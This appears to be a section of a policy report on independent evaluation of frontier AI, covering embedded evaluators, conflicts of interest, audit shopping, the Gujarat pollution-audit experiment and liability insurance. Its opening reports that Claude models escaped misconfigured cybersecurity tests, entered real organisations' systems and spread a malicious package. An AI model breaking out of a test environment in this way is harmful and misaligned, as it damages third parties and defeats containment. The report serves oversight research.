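Outside testers can also cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests, reached the open internet and entered the systems of real organisations. The contractor Irregular had misconfigured the tests.

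Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the faulty tests dated back to April, about three months before Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

This weakens the case that a specialist private firm will be more competent than a government. But OpenAI's own tests also failed to contain its agents, and so did UK AISI's in July. These failures suggest that someone other than the tester should inspect a dangerous test environment before a model is run in it. California's rules for removing licensed verifiers must cover cybersecurity lapses, but they apply only after the damage has occurred.

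METR is investigating the Anthropic incidents. In August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone else. But METR had itself suffered two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies is an obvious target, so a small evaluator needs much better security than most organisations its size.

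### Money, staff and commercial services

METR had about 30 employees in April 2026 and relied mainly on philanthropy, according to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that METR has since announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. That is nearly five times CAISI's annual budget, although donors may spread the money over several years.

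Despite its funding, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to its chief executive, Beth Barnes (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Even with plenty of investment, new verifiers could find themselves hiring staff away from METR, UK AISI and each other.

METR doesn't charge developers for assessing their risks, but it accepts free access and computing from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A developer could make METR's work much harder by ending that support.

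The writer Kevin Bass alleges a conflict of interest in METR's funding. He says much of it ultimately comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, who holds Anthropic shares through a foundation. Moskovitz says the shares bring him "no personal benefit". Protos has not verified Bass's claims.

The commercial market has developed differently. BSI launched three AI schemes in October 2026, joining several established testing companies. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited one of them, DEKRA, in March to assess the same kinds of biometric systems. SGS and TÜV SÜD help companies prepare for the EU's AI Act, and TÜV Rheinland offers AI testing. Biometric Update reports that BSI cites a survey in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them.

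These companies sell what their customers want. A bank that installs a chatbot wants to know whether it answers correctly and whether the supplier manages risks properly. The bank has much less reason to pay for research into whether the underlying model could conceal a dangerous ability. Some commercial methods are improving, however. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service from AIUC and the AICPA, a body for American accountants. The service combines an established security examination with technical tests of AI agents and repeats the tests every quarter.

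There is demand for private assurance even without a law, but mainly for everyday commercial risks. This fits what Fathom has conceded about where competition works best.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. That day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which companies should monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess them. A committee of independent board members would oversee the response.

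The accord is voluntary, and it doesn't define who may do the assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from a requirement for qualified assessors, but she is right that the accord lacks these definitions.

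Anthropic acted first, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that the arrangement conflicts with an open letter from evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

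Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The six can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of outside evaluator.

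| Level | Evaluator named so far | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | None | More information | Without Anthropic's approval |
| Highest | METR | Close to an employee's | Without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions |

At the highest level, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's design. METR may then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed. These terms are much better than those OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators. UA.News calls METR the only evaluator at this level so far, so Accenture's role is unclear.

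It is too early to say how well the scheme works. METR's heavily redacted November report came from an older, separate agreement, so it is not a test of the new limits. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautions that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, so that no single evaluator is the only outsider with that access.

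Anthropic can still withdraw from these arrangements, because no law requires them. Governor Newsom has asked a group of experts whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers. OpenAI said in October that it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators, but by then it was in a dispute over how its employees had dealt with them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

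Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

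Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much with outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denies sharing any. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for looking at an executive's email. She says she once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with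 the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not said exactly what information the researchers mishandled, and it may have good reasons for keeping that private. A company must be able to discipline employees who leak secrets, even if they leak them to an evaluator.

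Outside audits could suffer even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who cannot tell which conversations with an auditor are safe will probably say less. Before such an investigation begins, the developer and its auditor should agree in writing on what staff may share and who decides doubtful cases. Whistleblower protections, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves out, would also help.

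### Have private bodies built the missing tools?

Third-party auditors have built some of the tests for advanced AI. METR's time horizon measure is widely used, Apollo has built tests for deception, and the Hugging Face team found a way to reconstruct a complicated incident from more than a thousand transcripts in a few weeks. This is good evidence that useful methods can come from outside both government and the AI companies.

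Third-party audits so far are only weak evidence for a regulatory market. METR does not compete for paying clients, and donors fund most of its work. The firms that do compete for clients have worked mostly on chatbots, management systems and compliance. A law that made frontier developers buy oversight might change that, but no country has tried one.

Private bodies have also not yet shown that their methods are reliable enough to license. The Hugging Face team could describe mistakes its AI assistants had made, but it could not measure how many others it had missed.

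Access to developers' models and transcripts has often mattered as much to audits as inventing better tests. The Hugging Face report became much more complete when OpenAI supplied more transcripts, and METR could compare four developers only because all four gave it access to their internal models. Governments could require such access now, without waiting for a market to produce better tests. They would still need evaluators who can use it well, and METR's trouble hiring suggests that there are too few.

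## Who pays the tester and who checks the tester

A developer that can choose its own evaluator can get a favorable result without bribery, by hiring the evaluator most likely to be satisfied and dropping the ones that aren't. Better tests will not solve this problem, because an evaluator can use an excellent test badly. It can give the model too little computing time, accept the developer's setup without question, or describe a worrying result in mild language.

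### Shopping for a pass

Suppose a system is unsafe, and each of five auditors has a 10 per cent chance of passing it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, a developer that can try all five and hide the failures has this chance of getting at least one pass:

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent

Every auditor in this example is honest and is right nine times out of ten. The result changes if the auditors' mistakes are related or some auditors are more lenient than others.

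| Situation | Chance that the unsafe system gets a pass |
|---|---|
| The developer must use one auditor, chosen at random | 10 per cent |
| It can try five auditors with independent errors | 41 per cent |
| It can try five auditors who always make the same mistakes | 10 per cent |
| It can try five auditors who share their mistakes in half of all cases | 25 per cent |
| It can try one auditor who passes half of all unsafe systems and four who never pass any | 50 per cent |

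Auditors who use the same tool tend to make the same mistakes, so a developer gains less by trying several of them. The last row is the most worrying because a developer that knows which auditor is lenient can choose that one without trying the others, even though the five auditors still have an average error rate of 10 per cent.

A duty to disclose failed audits would make it much less useful for developers to shop around for a pass. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and each auditor wrongly passes 10 per cent of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. If a single assigned auditor passes a system, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is unsafe. If the developer can secretly try up to five independent auditors until one passes the system, that chance rises to 29 per cent. If officials know that four auditors failed the system before the fifth passed it, they can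 be more than 99 per cent sure that it is unsafe.

The duty must also cover unfinished audits, or a developer could cancel a contract just before a bad report arrived. A law could require developers to register each audit before it starts and explain any that they end early. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive every report by a licensed verifier, which would close part of this gap. But developers could still ask several verifiers about their methods and hire the least demanding.

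### Credit ratings before 2008

The best-known warning comes from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and could in effect choose whichever agency offered the rating they wanted. Many mortgage-linked securities with top ratings later collapsed. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating this mistake.

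At least one rating agency had the information to rate securities more accurately than it did. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, summarises research by Griffin and Tang on the agency's ratings of securities built from bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

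Another study, by Strobl and Xia, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that investors paid and one that the bond issuers paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is a bad sign for frontier AI, where each verifier would depend on very few clients.

Later reforms were modest. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to require payment upfront, so their fees depended less on pleasing the issuer. Congress restricted what else agencies and auditors could sell to the companies they examined. But issuers could still choose and pay their own agency.

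### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that different payment rules can produce more honest audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and reported to the state's pollution board.

Gujarat's rules already included safeguards that people now propose for AI. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could remove auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors, and an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors had presumably not taken them. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost, which could lead to the same problem if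 nobody checks the quality of their work.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool of research money paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000.
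- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the other plants without telling the auditors. The auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and other fine particles, a major air pollutant, they reported that 93 per cent of plants complied, when only 41 per cent did. Most of these reports put the plant just below the limit, where it would attract little attention.

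The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Auditors under the new system still put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' measurements, so some false reporting continued.

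About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10 per cent of the plants.

Increasing government inspections alone did much less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the project by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, gives preliminary results in which doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from punishment. An AI verifier whose findings lead only to further reports could have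 the same problem.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, though some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. The auditors' pay came from research funds, so the experiment also doesn't show whether companies would accept a compulsory levy.

The biggest difference from AI is that engineers already knew how to measure soot. A second measurement could expose a false one, whereas two AI evaluators can honestly disagree or miss the same danger. The experiment is therefore good evidence that incentives affect honesty, but an honest evaluator can't use it to fix a test that doesn't work. Another difference is that Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign, while frontier AI has only a handful.

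### Pressure from access and jobs

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. They accept no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing, approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

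Transluce controls its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. Transluce will still give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused.

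Apollo's agreement has a different restriction, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings but also gives the company some control over evidence about itself.

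These terms fall short of the conditions in the evaluators' open letter of September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Fathom's Andrew Freedman, want:

- evaluators that frontier developers do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on their findings
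- several evaluation organisations at each developer, free to say where they disagree
- publication of methods, findings and evidence after a time-limited process for removing sensitive information
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report
- access equal to that of senior employees who do similar work, with exceptions for customers' data

Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

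The evaluators' independence rules have gaps too. The forum promotes a standard, AEF-1, that includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this question doesn't cover recent jobs or pending job offers. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but METR could truthfully answer "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

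Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but OpenAI might reasonably worry about a rival's interest in the result.

Charitable funding doesn't remove every conflict either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He does not show that these ties have changed any finding, and his argument is mainly about whether the public can trust the arrangement. The ties are still a good reason to disclose donors' investments and evaluators' recent employers.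 A long ban on former employees would be harder to justify while so few people have the necessary skills.

### Separating the payment from the choice of evaluator

Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors.

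This would stop a developer from rewarding a mild report with another contract. The fund would have to be compulsory, because with five voluntary contributors, a developer angry about a report could withdraw a fifth of the money. A modest levy would raise enough. If five companies each spent $10 billion over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, and paid half a per cent of that into the fund, it would receive about $83 million a year, more than five times CAISI's present budget.

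Pooling the money does little if developers still choose the evaluator, because a strict evaluator would get no work. Duflo and colleagues therefore recommended that Gujarat's pollution board assign auditors at random each year. A government could do the same for AI, after excluding evaluators with a conflict of interest or the wrong expertise. Random assignment also makes it harder for officials to send a hostile evaluator to a company they dislike.

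Frontier models are more complicated than textile factories, so changing evaluators every year might waste months of learning. A fixed term of two or three years, which the developer could not end early, would be more practical. Developers should be able to object to a particular person on security grounds, but an official should decide whether the objection is reasonable.

Several evaluators with equal access would also be less likely to miss a danger. If five independent auditors each had a 10 per cent chance of missing it, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But requiring all five to approve would also block many safe systems. If each auditor wrongly failed 10 per cent of safe systems, a safe system would have only a 59 per cent chance of passing all five. It would be better to give officials every report, including the reasons for disagreement, and let them decide.

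Publication rights make all these arrangements easier to check, because outsiders can compare reports and notice when a developer has narrowed the questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer and report publicly whether the evidence supports them. That makes it harder to hide a bad result in vague language. But a developer could make only claims that are easy to support, so the government should specify some that every developer must defend. Evaluators also need a legal right to return, because publication can't stop a developer from denying them access next time.

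### Making insurers risk their own money

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers that developers hire. A verifier that misses a danger may lose its reputation, but an insurer would have to pay for the harm. The insurer would therefore have a reason to charge careless developers more and to fund tests that distinguish them from careful ones.

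Insurers can sometimes fund prevention as well as price risk. Another post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the homeowner doesn't gain from that extra protection. An insurer that covers the whole street does gain from it, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might fund a test that all of them could use.

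This argument is much weaker for losses too large to insure. In the earlier example, a model had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If its insurer can pay at most $5 billion, society's expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the insurer's is only $50 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $5 billion a year on average, but it would save the insurer only $25 million. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. The insurer would also have about a 90 per cent chance of collecting premiums for a decade without a disaster, so its managers might look successful despite the size of the risk.

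AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, which regulators could require as a condition of a licence. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but they could lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. The price of the bonds would give the public some idea of how investors saw the risk. The payout would still be limited, though, and investors would need good tests to set a sensible price.

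A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making AI companies share liability for one another's disasters. They might then insure each other, as many large American law firms do, and would have a reason to watch their competitors' safety practices. AI companies probably understand these risks better than ordinary insurers. But the companies would then be judging one another, and they could agree on standards that suited them all.

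Insurers also lack the records they need to set prices. They can estimate the risk of house fires from many past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

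Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US authorities for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If the law required insurance that no company would sell, it would in effect ban frontier AI. To avoid that, the government would have to provide the insurance itself, and would then need its own estimate of the risk.

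Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to make insurance for frontier AI possible, because insurers currently lack a trusted outside assessment. So insurance could help pay for verifiers, but it can't replace them. Insurance is most promising for common harms that produce regular claims, such as false statements by chatbots or faulty software. For catastrophes, compulsory cover could compensate some victims and make developers pay for part of the risk, but a government would still need direct safety rules.

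### How a government could check the verifiers

A government can check whether verifiers are honest without building every test itself. It can repeat a sample of their audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Officials should choose the sample after the verifier has finished, so that the verifier cannot take extra care with those audits. To make the audits repeatable, the developer would have to keep the exact version of the model, and the verifier would have to keep its software, instructions and full records.

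Officials would sometimes need to rerun the original test and sometimes try a different method. Rerunning the test can expose invented results or careless work, but if the test is badly designed, the second result will be just as misleading. A different method can reveal the flawed design, but officials can't tell from a disagreement alone which evaluator is right. Small differences may also come from chance, so officials need to decide in advance how large a difference calls for an investigation.

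The small number of frontier models makes sampling less effective. Suppose one verifier carries out 30 assessments a year and officials repeat six of them (20 per cent). If the verifier gave false results as often as auditors did under Gujarat's old system, and repeating an assessment always exposed a false result, officials would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 5 per cent of the results were false, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. With so few assessments, it would make sense to repeat half of them or more, at least while a verifier is new.

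Planted-flaw trials could continue after a verifier gets its licence. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's theoretical argument for the same idea, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. The trials must include harmless models, or a verifier could get a perfect score by calling every model dangerous. Officials could then link part of the verifier's fee to its accuracy, as Duflo's team did in Gujarat.

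The government must also be willing to revoke licences. This is difficult if there are only three verifiers and the other two are busy. Officials would be more likely to act if they could impose smaller penalties, such as withholding a fee, assigning less work or requiring supervision. They should also have a plan for moving a developer to another verifier, so that revoking a licence does not leave a model unchecked.

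For this work, the government would need engineers who can run frontier models securely and get their best performance, researchers who can plant realistic flaws, statisticians, and specialists in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It would also need a legal right of access to the models and records. A staff of 25, at $500,000 each including equipment and computing, would cost $12.5 million a year. That is far less than the cost of building and running every test, but it would use most of CAISI's current budget.

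Somebody should check the government's work too. A national auditor could repeat some of the AI agency's checks and publish the results, as New York State's comptroller did with New York City's checks on hiring audits.

### When an audit becomes a formality

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that compulsory audits can encourage companies to do as little as possible. He told Jefferson Public Radio that when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, assessors may find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, worries instead that companies will test their models just to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

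The evidence from Gujarat partly supports both of them. Its compulsory audits had become almost worthless but improved greatly when the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. So a legal duty to hire an auditor is not enough by itself, but it can work if the auditor has good reasons to tell the truth. O'Shaughnessy's concern still matters for AI because evaluators often need employees to volunteer information that isn't on any checklist.

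CDT's guidelines say a useful assessment requires skills in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Assessors should examine the incentives inside the company as well as its technology. A safety team may have excellent tests, for example, but little influence if managers earn bonuses for releasing models quickly. CDT also warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk or protect companies more than the public.

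Few organisations have all these skills, which is another reason to use several evaluators. A law could also reserve part of every audit, perhaps a fifth of the hours, for questions the evaluator chooses after seeing the company's systems. The fixed questions in the rest of the audit would let officials compare developers, while the reserved hours would let the evaluator follow up unexpected findings. The developer should not be able to veto the evaluator's questions, but it could ask an official to protect customers' data or dangerous technical details.
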